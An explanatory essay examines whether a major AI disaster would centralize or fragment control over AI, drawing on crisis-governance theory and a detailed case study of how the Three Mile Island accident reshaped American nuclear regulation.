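# Would a Major AI Incident Centralize or Fragment Control over AI?

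## How crises change who is in charge

Control over a technology is the power to decide who may build it, how people may use it and what happens when it fails. Companies, regulators, legislatures, courts and international bodies usually share that power, and their shares often shift after a disaster. Governments have set up new regulators after industrial accidents, merged departments after terrorist attacks and signed treaties after environmental damage. Authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is divided among the companies that build it, national governments, American states and the European Union, and nobody knows which of them would hold more after a serious AI disaster.

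Three terms describe the possible outcomes. Centralization shifts decision power over a technology to fewer bodies or to a higher level of government. Fragmentation spreads it among more bodies whose rules or claims overlap or conflict. Lock-in occurs when rules or institutions made in haste persist after the reasons for them have weakened, because they are hard to undo.

Mad cow disease led to all three. In March 1996 the British government announced that the cattle disease had probably infected people. Within about a week the European Commission banned exports of British beef worldwide, which moved a decision from London to Brussels. The Commission lifted the ban in 1999, but France kept its own until 2002, so for three years two authorities had contradictory rules for the same meat. Britain had quickly banned meat from most cattle older than thirty months, and it kept that rule until late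 2005, more than two years after its own food safety agency advised that testing could replace it. The scare also spread to an unrelated technology. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's list of events that activists used to press for rules on a technology, includes mad cow disease in its section on genetically modified crops. Opposition to the crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets withdrew them, and national bans grew into an unofficial EU moratorium that was still in place when the list was published.

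### Four places where control can move

Authority can move between agencies of the same government, as it did on a large scale when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks. These moves start turf fights, in which agencies, committees or levels of government compete for powers or budgets.

Control can also move between national and local government. In the United States, federal law can override state law (preemption), and much of the argument after a disaster is about whether it should. The Constitution and custom limit federal control. For instance, the federal government does not run the country's schools, which has shaped its responses to school shootings.

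A crisis can change whether government or companies write the safety rules. Before 1990, American law largely let shipowners choose between single and double hulls for their tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about ten million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress phased in a requirement for double hulls. The opposite arrangement is industry self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own safety rules, alone or through a joint body.

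Authority can also move internationally, either up to a treaty or an international organization, or back to national governments that no longer trust one. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, member states gave up the freedom to keep making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

A crisis can centralize control in some places and fragment it in others. After mad cow disease, Brussels gained power over British farm exports, while supermarkets decided for themselves what to stop selling.

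### Windows and focusing events

The most influential explanation in political science of why a disaster might shift authority comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for a 1984 book. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning the mood and balance of power at the time. A new law becomes likely when someone joins the three. The short period when this is possible is called a policy window, and the people who do the joining are called policy entrepreneurs. They often have a favorite solution ready and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

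A window can open because an indicator such as the unemployment rate worsens, or because of a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. Kingdon also counted the spread of a symbol or a politician's personal experience as focusing events. Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises his earlier work, proposes dropping both and keeping only events that happen in a particular place at a particular time. He defines a *potential* focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, strikes a specific community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. The event is only "potential" at first because nobody can tell how much it focused attention until its effects show, typically over the next two years.

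The concentration of harm matters more than the total amount. Flying is safer than driving, but aviation has far more focusing events because a crash kills many people at once. Timing matters too. Kingdon found that the transport specialists who mentioned air accidents all did so in 1979, after a collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a crash in Chicago in 1979. If the same holds for AI, a single blackout would probably move lawmakers more than thousands of small frauds.

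The 2019 paper retracts Birkland's earlier expectation that a focusing event would make its own causes clearer, so that lawmakers would learn what had failed and repair it. After the Columbine High School shooting in 1999, reporters and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents, indifferent communities and thin school budgets. Federal law then provided for harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security and violence prevention. Congress had few other tools because its power over schools and entertainment was limited and the National Rifle Association's influence ruled out gun control. Birkland now expects a burst of explanations right after an event and a steady narrowing afterwards. Supporters of change have to hurry because attention fades and the drawbacks of bold action become clearer with time, so their opponents can wait.

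If a disaster mostly causes existing ideas to be put into practice, the body that takes charge is likely to be whichever one has a drafted plan and the legal power to carry it out. That could be a national security department, a state legislature or a trade association, and the size of the disaster is a poor guide to which.

### Do groups under threat centralize?

Organizational psychology offers a more definite prediction. In 1981, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed several decades of research on stress, group conformity and failing organizations and proposed a "threat-rigidity effect." They proposed that when something threatens the vital interests of a person, group or organization, attention narrows, information flows through fewer channels, and control shifts to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. In their account, these changes push the group back toward the responses it knows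 best.

People who cite this work often leave out its conditions. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the article on a website about teams at work, the three researchers expected a group to unite behind its leaders when it blamed the threat on an outside source and thought it could win. If the group blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted less cohesion, unstable leadership, dissent and looser control. They did not think rigidity was always a mistake. An old and successful routine may be the right answer to a small change, but it becomes dangerous when the change is so large that past experience no longer applies.

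For AI, the condition about blame may matter most. Under the theory, a disaster that the public blames on a foreign attacker should tighten control, and one that it blames on careless regulators or laboratories at home should loosen it. The evidence is thinner than the theory's fame suggests, though. Staw and colleagues reviewed existing studies and ran no new ones, much of the material on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s, and they acknowledged that "threat" and "control" had different meanings across the studies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work on threat rigidity and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and had done little to establish when it holds. The theory also concerns control inside an organization, so it is a stretch to apply it to a country in which Congress, fifty states and several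 large companies each have their own leaders.

The most direct challenge came from three scholars of crisis management, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin, in their 1993 article "Crisis Decision Making: The Centralization Thesis Revisited", reprinted in Boin's 2008 collection *Crisis Management*. The article begins by distinguishing three meanings of centralization in a crisis. A few executives and their closest advisers may make the decisions, the national government may take over from local ones, or the public may want a strong leader and accept emergency rule while parliament stays quiet. The three scholars accepted that all of these happen, and that many laws and contingency plans assume they will. But they objected that researchers had based this picture on international confrontations, such as the approach of the First World War, and had studied presidents and cabinets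 while neglecting the people on the spot.

Across a wider range of crises, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin found seven other patterns. Sometimes control moves downward without anyone planning it. After the explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, flight managers on the ground gradually gave up part of their command to the astronauts. Dutch police commanders facing riots in the early 1980s found that it took too long to request reinforcements formally through the mayor, the provincial governor and the Home Office, so they telephoned one another and got permission later. Sometimes governments decentralize on purpose. American presidents since Eisenhower have authorized certain military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if an enemy strike disables Washington.

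In other cases nobody at the top takes control. At the Heizel stadium in Brussels in 1985, where 39 people died before a football final, the Belgian interior minister chose to stay at home and let officials at the ground decide whether to play the match. Critics attacked this choice, but the minister had judged that those officials knew more. This is called a non-decision. Paralysis is worse, as in 1966, when the mayor of Amsterdam received increasingly urgent notes about a mob heading for a newspaper office and put them aside without telling the advisers in the room. Leaders may also practice strategic evasion by insisting that the problem belongs to somebody else, as when a ministry treats an industrial dispute as a matter for the police. Events can also move too fast for the chain of command. East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 because the crowd in front of them left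 little alternative.

The remaining pattern, bureaucratic politics, bears most directly on what happens after a disaster. Agencies continue to compete during an emergency. A crisis tests whether a civil defense office or a special police unit deserves to exist, and its chiefs know that budgets and staff will be up for redistribution afterwards. Different branches of the American armed forces competed destructively even while planning the mission to rescue hostages in Iran. A crisis center that looks like a single point of command on an organization chart may in practice be a place where rival agencies bargain.

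'T Hart and colleagues turned these observations into eight hypotheses. They proposed that what happens depends on how much time people think they have, whether the system was rigid and hierarchical ("mechanistic") or flexible ("pragmatic") before the crisis, and whether one looks at the top of the system or at people in the field.

| Perceived time pressure | Structure before the crisis | Decisions at the top | Operations in the field |
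|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mechanistic | Further centralization | Paralysis |
| High | Pragmatic | Informal decentralization or evasion | Events dictate the response |
| Low | Mechanistic | Centralization, with rivalry between agencies | Execution by set program, with rivalry between agencies |
| Low | Pragmatic | Formal decentralization, with rivalry between agencies | Many bodies act separately, with rivalry between agencies |

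The cases show that the exceptions are real, but not how common each pattern is, because the authors picked them to illustrate exceptions and offered the hypotheses for others to test. Their general expectation that rivalry grows with the time available is still very useful. Agencies put their differences aside for minutes or hours, then take them up again. Legislatures usually rewrite the division of authority months after the event, when agencies are fighting hardest over it. A country might therefore start with one commander in the first week and have six claimants to authority later in the first year.

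### What stays behind

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs's account of the growth of the American federal government, makes the best-known claim about the longer run, which is that state power works like a ratchet. It expands during a war or depression and partly shrinks when the emergency ends, but stays greater than it would otherwise have been. Officials in an emergency prefer commands to taxes because conscription and price controls hide costs that taxes would make visible, and the commands leave agencies and court precedents behind. People also get used to these powers, so what looked like an intrusion before the crisis looks normal afterward.

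The spending record is partial evidence against the idea that crises permanently expand government. US federal spending rose from just under a tenth of national income in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, but by 1948 it had fallen to around 12 percent, only slightly above its prewar share. Washington also closed the War Production Board and dropped most price controls within about a year of victory. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world, so war cannot be the whole explanation for big government. Higgs answered part of this by arguing that the scope of the government's authority over economic life matters more than its budget. That is a fair point, but it makes his claim hard to test, because nobody can observe how far that authority would have reached without the crisis. If it was already growing, measuring only from the start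 of the crisis would make the crisis look like the cause.

Higgs wrote about how much power the state holds over society. His work therefore addresses the balance between government and companies, but not the other three places where control could centralize or fragment. A crisis can strengthen a state while also dividing it, for example if five agencies start regulating something that none regulated before.

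### Whether a single authority for AI would be a good thing

Even if a disaster created the political will to put AI under a single authority, whether to do so would be a separate question. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined it at the international level in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the history of trade and environmental treaties. They define centralization as one umbrella body having authority over an issue, and fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum, with world trade near the centralized end and environmental protection toward the fragmented end.

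The first advantage of a central body is power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental treaties have no such central body, and they have worked against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries replaced chemicals that damage ozone with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and then took decades to agree on an amendment to cut them back. A single body is also easier to take part in, since poor countries and civil society groups cannot send delegates to every meeting of every forum. Several bodies that each need machine learning experts will compete for the same few people.

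But centralizing control through international agreement is slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Technology changes faster than that, and Cihon and colleagues also expect AI talks to be slow because a few states hold most of the stakes and companies know more than governments do. A central body can also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, adapts badly to problems outside its original mission, and may discredit better proposals that come later if it fails in public. Strict rules drive away the powerful states whose membership matters most, but rules mild enough to keep them may achieve little. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote,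 but the United States later withdrew.

Forum shopping and coordination each provide arguments for and against centralizing control. When there are many institutions, governments and companies can forum shop, which means taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Powerful states have done this to weaken rules they disliked, but campaigners also did it to get a ban on landmines when the existing forum stalled. A single body can impose coordination, but separate trade agreements gradually merged into the WTO over decades without one.

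Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body would be better than a patchwork, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend designs that allow for revision, such as periodic renegotiation or a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

They were writing about deliberate choice in a calm period, and a disaster changes the balance of their arguments. Urgency can shorten negotiations and bring in reluctant powers, which weakens the objections about slowness and participation. It also leaves less time for design, on which their conclusion depends. So governments may be most likely to create a poor central authority when it is easiest to create one. The Montreal Protocol, signed two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, is a mild example. It is among the most successful treaties ever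 made, but it still locked in the wrong substitute for a generation.

### Five questions to put to a crisis

Reactor accidents, terrorist attacks, oil spills, pandemics and computer break-ins have little in common technically, but they can be compared by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who gained authority? The gain may show up in any of the four places, so the answer has to name the body and the power.
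2. Who kept or lost it? Bodies that survive a scandal with their powers intact are easy to overlook, and companies often do.
3. What rivalry followed? This covers turf fights at home and competing claims by other countries.
4. How fast did officials write the rules? Speed favors ideas that were lying ready, whether or not they address the cause. Birkland's book *Lessons of Disaster*, as Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, points out, separates policy change from policy learning, and a fast rule can easily be the former without the latter.
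5. How easily could anyone undo them? An executive order can go in an afternoon. A statute needs a majority that cares enough to reopen it, and a treaty needs the other parties. A sunset clause reverses the burden, since supporters must then find the votes to keep the rule alive.

### The crises nobody remembers

Any list of famous disasters is biased toward those that led to reform. People remember Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* partly because laws and treaties followed, and writers choose the disasters they remember. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and it makes reform after a disaster look more likely than it is.

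AI Impacts compiled its list of warning signs with lessons for AI in mind, and the selection reflects that. It describes warning signs as events that put pressure on policymakers and lead to policies that matter for decades, so an event that led to no such policies hardly qualifies. Only two of the twelve entries lack a clear policy result. One is extreme weather, which may make people somewhat more worried about climate change but has an unclear effect on climate policy. The other is the hypothesis that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. The pandemic killed millions of people, and the suspicion led to some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but not to a significant change in policy.

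Even within the list, the size of the response did not match the amount of harm. The compilers rate the damage from Three Mile Island as too small to measure and list none from the cloning of Dolly the sheep, yet they link both to large effects on an industry. Some writers on AI risk hope for a warning shot, a limited disaster that alerts people to the possibility of a much larger one. The ten entries support that hope, but the other two should worry those writers.

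Birkland concedes the same weakness in the academic literature. Scholars who study focusing events tend to work on disaster-prone fields, and so may be choosing cases by their outcome. Birkland also suggests that if school shootings or hurricanes become frequent enough, later ones may have less effect than the first and eventually stop drawing attention. AI incidents could also lose their effect if they are frequent and small.

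Testing whether disasters lead to policy change requires counting all of them, including the unremarkable ones. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries. The researchers compared the number of events, deaths, losses and people affected between 2007 and 2011 with each country's own long-term average, then checked whether the countries hit harder than usual had improved their disaster policies more by 2015. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, and it stayed that way when they changed the baseline period or allowed for national income.

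The results of that study call for some caution because governments scored their own progress, on a scale from 1 to 5. Floods are also more familiar than failures of a new technology, and the scores measure how much policy a country has, not which body controls it. Still, as a base rate, the finding gives reason to doubt that a disaster will bring reform. The results also varied greatly by country. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both lost far more people to natural hazards in those years than their histories would suggest, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, one of the largest gains in the sample, while Japan's barely moved.

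## Three Mile Island and nuclear power in the United States

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979 did little physical harm. Yet in *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called it the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The accident both centralized and fragmented control over nuclear power. The NRC, the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, got a stronger chairman, and the electric companies set up a shared organization to inspect their plants. Meanwhile, counties and states found that they could keep a finished reactor from opening.

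### What failed and who was in charge

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the water supply to the steam generators of the station's second reactor failed and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. Thinking the system held too much water, the operators cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

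President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member inquiry two weeks later under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, found that people living within five miles had received on average about a tenth of a year's natural radiation. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The financial damage was far greater, at an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion. The commission attributed the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and earlier warnings that nobody had followed up. In September 1977 a similar sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also turned off the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, then wrote a memo urging the firm to send its customers clear instructions, but it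 had sent none by the time of the accident thirteen months later.

Nobody was clearly in charge of the emergency. The utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran the plant under an NRC license, but local and county governments were primarily responsible for protecting residents, and no community within five miles had an emergency plan. Federal agencies had been drafting a joint response plan since 1974 but had not finished it, partly because they disagreed over jurisdiction.

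On the third day, a Friday, the NRC's senior staff in Maryland recommended an evacuation, relying on incomplete and partly wrong reports. The same morning, Pennsylvania's radiation office told Governor Dick Thornburgh that no protective action was necessary. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then suggested that pregnant women and young children leave, and Thornburgh advised those within five miles to go. Over the weekend, some NRC officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor would explode. Planners hurriedly prepared to evacuate people within 10 and 20 miles of the plant, which had previously needed a plan for only two miles. The five commissioners spent their time on the details and on drafting a press release.

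The White House and the governor restored some order by agreeing on who would speak. Harold Denton, an NRC official whom Carter sent to the site, would describe the state of the plant, the governor's office would handle evacuation, and the White House would speak about federal relief. But from Saturday the governor's office stopped inviting the state's emergency director to its briefings, and county officials, who would have had to carry out an evacuation, learned about the reactor from the news. This is close to what 't Hart and colleagues expected when a rigid system is short of time: decisions are concentrated at the top while people in the field wait.

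### One chairman in place of one administrator

The Kemeny Commission reported on October 30, 1979, seven months after the accident. It doubted that the NRC's five equal commissioners could manage an emergency, or even the agency. The commissioners seemed unsure what their job was. Congress had split the NRC off from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the inquiry thought some of the promotional attitude had survived. It therefore proposed replacing the five-member commission with a new agency inside the executive branch. A single administrator from outside the NRC would run it, and the president could dismiss that administrator at will. An oversight committee of up to fifteen members would monitor the new agency and the industry.

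Replacing the commission with a single administrator was the most centralized option available, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, was among its opponents. GAO was as harsh about the NRC's record as Kemeny's panel had been and called the agency's first five years complacent. But its testimony, *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, held that a commission was the better form for deciding nuclear policy and that the chairman needed more power over daily operations. A five-member commission is slow, but no single election or dismissal can change its policy, whereas an administrator who serves at the president's pleasure can quickly change policy in either direction.

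Carter sided with the auditors. In *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, delivered on December 7, 1979, Carter (1979) accepted that government and industry had serious shortcomings but kept the NRC's five-member commission. He also asked the NRC to end its pause in licensing within six months. On March 27, 1980, he sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*. Under the plan, the full commission kept control of policy, rules and rulings on individual cases. The chairman became the principal executive officer and official spokesman, and took over the commission's functions in an emergency at a licensed plant.

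Congress thought even this plan gave the chairman too much power. After hearings, Carter (1980) amended it on May 5 to require the chairman to delegate staff appointments and day-to-day administration to the agency's executive director. The accident had produced a general demand for one accountable person, but the amendment reduced that person's power within six weeks of the plan's submission.

The 1980 arrangement left a rivalry between the chairman and the other commissioners that came into the open after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Chairman Gregory Jaczko used his emergency powers for a reactor that the NRC did not regulate, and colleagues complained that he had not properly told them. The other four commissioners took their grievances about his leadership to the White House that autumn, and he announced his resignation the next year. The U.S. Code now requires a chairman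 to notify the other commissioners and several committees of Congress within a day of starting to use the powers. Otherwise the 1980 arrangement has held, and the NRC's regulations, as published by FindLaw, still give the chairman ultimate authority over the agency's work in an emergency.

In December 1979, Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead in emergency planning outside the plant fences. The Kemeny Commission had wanted one federal body to take charge of it. Carter had proposed FEMA in 1978 to merge several disaster offices, and it opened on April 1, 1979, while engineers at the reactor were still worried about the hydrogen bubble. This fits Kingdon's account well, since Carter had proposed the agency before the accident. But the NRC kept the final decision on every license, including how much weight to give FEMA's judgment of whether state and local plans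 would work.

### The companies police one another

The electric companies responded fastest. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a set of slides by a former utility executive, dates the institute's founding to less than six months after the accident. No statute or executive order required the companies to create it. The Kemeny Commission argued that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence" and named the new institute as a possible way to do so.

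INPO, based in Atlanta, is a private body funded by the utilities. Its evaluation teams, which include experienced employees borrowed from other utilities, spend days or weeks inside a plant watching how people work. NRC inspectors in the 1970s often checked paperwork instead. The Kemeny Commission had noted that the main inspector for the damaged reactor completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. INPO also accredits training, analyzes mishaps across the industry and sends help to weak plants. It grades each plant after an evaluation but doesn't publish the grade.

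Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied the institute from inside. His book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes its method as "communitarian regulation", in which a group of companies enforces shared standards on its own members because each depends on the others. The title refers to every utility's belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and Congress against all of them, so that a badly run plant threatened the owners of well-run ones.

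The pressure worked mainly through embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at a yearly conference where chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive could ignore a federal inspector's letter, but at the conference his peers saw his plant at the bottom of the list. If that failed, INPO could write to a company's directors. The NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years, and in early 1988 INPO's president sent the owner a damning letter. The owner's chairman and president soon left.

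Insurance made INPO membership hard to refuse. Utilities insure much of their property and their replacement power through a mutual company, which expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Devanney, a nuclear advocate who writes a combative blog, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that INPO was created because of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners must contribute if one plant's damages exceed its own coverage, and Devanney says the accident made them realize that they were insuring one another.

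The first claim is plausible, but the second is probably overstated. In 1979 the most an owner owed under that scheme was $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than the accident at Three Mile Island cost. Congress did not raise the limit to $63 million until 1988. Fear of a national shutdown better explains why rival companies agreed so quickly in 1979, while insurance better explains why none of them left later.

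Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and no American plant has had another meltdown. It is unclear how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was tightening its own rules throughout, and executives listened to INPO partly to avoid more NRC regulation. At Peach Bottom, years of private criticism had achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. Secrecy also carries risks. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 mishap had foreshadowed the accident, found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football almost through the lid of the reactor. The hole had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

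The Kemeny Commission wanted a federal agency to accredit the schools that trained reactor operators, but INPO took over that work too. Although Congress told the NRC in 1982 to set training requirements, the NRC issued a policy statement in 1985 that largely left the matter to INPO's accreditation. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993, and INPO continued to accredit training.

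This success was possible partly because most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, which could tell one another about their failures without losing customers. AI companies compete with one another, so they would have more reason than the utilities did to hide their accidents, even though they would have the same reason to fear a rival's.

### A county that refused to plan

Power also moved down to state and local governments. The NRC's emergency rules of August 1980 set a zone about ten miles in radius around each plant and barred the agency from granting a full license unless it found "reasonable assurance" that officials could and would protect the people inside. Before the accident, states could submit emergency plans voluntarily, and the NRC licensed plants with or without them. Under the new rules, licensing depended on the cooperation of sheriffs, bus drivers and school superintendents.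 This became a veto for local governments, though nobody in Washington seems to have intended one.

The Long Island Lighting Company (Lilco) was then finishing the Shoreham reactor on the north shore of Long Island, in Suffolk County, New York. Long Island is narrow, and people fleeing by road have to drive west toward New York City. In February 1983 the county legislature decided that no plan could evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Lilco wrote its own plan, in which company employees would direct traffic, but in 1985 a state court ruled that a private company could not exercise police powers. In a survey of the industry that year, Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counted Shoreham's completion, after 12 years and $4.2 billion, among the industry's successes.

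Federal agencies then disagreed about what the refusal meant. FEMA observed a drill at Shoreham in February 1986, and its regional director, Frank Petrone, wrote that without state and county participation he could not give reasonable assurance that the public would be safe. FEMA's headquarters told him to remove the sentence, and he resigned. The Chernobyl disaster, a few weeks later, hardened opposition to the plant on Long Island. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could license a plant based on the utility's own plan, assuming that local officials would do their best in a real emergency whatever they had said beforehand. In 1988 President Reagan issued an order letting FEMA step in where local governments would not plan.

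The federal government had formally won, and in April 1989 the NRC gave Shoreham a full-power license. But Lilco had already agreed with Cuomo to give up the plant. The company sold it to a state authority for one dollar in return for rate increases that kept the company solvent, and customers paid for a reactor that had cost more than $5 billion and never sold any power. The county lost the legal argument but stopped the plant by delaying it, because Lilco's debts grew each year the dispute continued.

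Delay did not always stop a plant. Part of the ten-mile zone around the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire lies in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, also refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC used the 1987 rule to license Seabrook in 1990, after its main owner had gone bankrupt. A state's refusal could therefore block a plant only temporarily, and the effect of the delay depended on how much the company had borrowed.

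In a related case in April 1983, the Supreme Court upheld a 1976 California law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company had argued that federal law preempted it. The Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but held that states kept their traditional power over whether a power plant is needed and what it may cost. It accepted California's explanation that its motive was economic, since reactors without anywhere to send their waste might have to close, and did not look for other motives.

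One day earlier, the same Court had ruled against residents near Three Mile Island who wanted the NRC to consider the psychological harm of restarting the station's undamaged first reactor. The justices held unanimously that the agency had no duty to do so. Opponents of nuclear power could see from the two rulings that a state might win if it objected to a reactor because of its price, but would lose if it objected because people feared it.

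California passed its law three years before the accident, so the accident did not cause it. The accident did make people more receptive to such laws, and it added a second way to limit reactors through the planning rules. By the 1980s, several states had similar limits. The power to approve a reactor, which had seemed almost entirely federal in the 1960s, was now shared by the federal government, the states and, in practice, some counties.

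### Did the accident end reactor building?

The popular story is that American nuclear construction stopped because of Three Mile Island. The post *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, quotes a 2006 magazine article that calls this the received wisdom and an op-ed that repeats it. If the story were true, the accident would be a strong example of a crisis that changes a technology's future. Wallace's slides give the same impression, listing 100 new plants cancelled and no new license for 32 years after the accident.

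Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident in March 1979. The usual tallies put the total at about 120, so utilities cancelled roughly 50 reactors before the accident and 70 after it. (Wallace's figure of 100 is hard to reconcile with this.) Orders had collapsed even earlier, from about forty reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, and utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and reactors cost several times what their builders had promised. Hultman and Koomey accept that safety worries fed public opposition, but conclude that the industry was already in serious economic trouble.

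Reactor construction continued after the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission counted 72 operating reactors and another 92 with construction permits. By 1990 the country had 112 in operation, so around forty opened in the decade after the accident, which is often blamed for killing the industry. A friendlier regulator did not revive the industry quickly. The NRC approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and they opened in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a total cost of more than $30 billion.

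Although 40 percent of the cancellations came before the accident, the others might not have happened without it. Some owners gave up on nearly complete plants, in part because new safety requirements kept changing the design and every extra year added interest. The accident probably ended a number of half-built reactor projects, most clearly Shoreham. But it did not cause the collapse in orders, which was over before the accident. A count that began in March 1979 would miss that earlier collapse, and the same problem weakens Higgs's ratchet.

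### What lasted, and what it takes to undo it

The changes differ in how quickly people made them and in what it would take to reverse them.

| Change | Time after the accident | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Under 6 months | The member companies, with their insurer's consent |
| FEMA's lead on off-site planning | 8 months | A presidential decision, though later laws and rules rely on it |
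| Stronger NRC chairman | 12 months to the first draft | An act of Congress |
| Ten-mile emergency zones | 17 months | A new NRC rule, after public comment |
| Local refusal as a de facto veto | About 4 years, at Shoreham | The NRC's 1987 rule, which weakened it |

The ten-mile emergency planning zone is the best example of lock-in. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had advised against basing emergency plans on fixed distances, and wanted each site to study several kinds of accident and match the response to each. The NRC instead set a ten-mile zone, which in Pennsylvania replaced a two-mile one. Its planners had proposed that distance in a December 1978 report, before the accident, so the NRC was again adopting an existing proposal. The ten-mile zone applied to nearly every large plant for more than four decades, and the NRC did not let small and advanced reactors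 use a zone that fits their hazard until 2023.

Kemeny's panel also warned that when rules grow too voluminous, they can make plants less safe, because people come to equate compliance with safety. The NRC nevertheless responded to the accident with an action plan of well over a hundred items. In Birkland's terms, much of this was policy change, and more of the learning happened at INPO, where inspectors concentrated on how people ran the plants.

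The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* dates the first wave of pressure to loosen the rules to the 1990s, under a Republican Congress. A senator threatened deep cuts to the NRC's budget in 1998, and in 2000 the agency introduced lighter oversight that focused on the largest risks. Several states, including Wisconsin and Kentucky, later repealed their limits on new plants. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to work more efficiently.

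The attempt to undo the whole structure began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Three weeks later he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. A separate order had already subjected independent agencies' major rules to White House review. In effect, the president gained much of the control over nuclear regulation that Kemeny's panel had wanted presidents to have. The panel had wanted someone to answer for safety, but Trump used the control mainly to speed up licensing.

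The order did not itself change any reactor rule, because the NRC must first publish proposals and answer comments. In July 2026 the NRC published a 553-page proposal on licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). That month it also proposed dropping a safety principle that has kept radiation exposure to a minimum for 50 years (ABC News, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The principle is older than the accident, so the order reaches well beyond the rules of 1980. In September 2026 the president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance counted eight proposals in July and August alone and judged that the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rewrite (*NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

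*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final on October 22, 2026. The change lets companies support applications with data from reactors that the energy and defense departments have tested. It took 17 months, as long as the emergency rules had taken after the accident, so procedure slowed repeal about as much as it had slowed reform.

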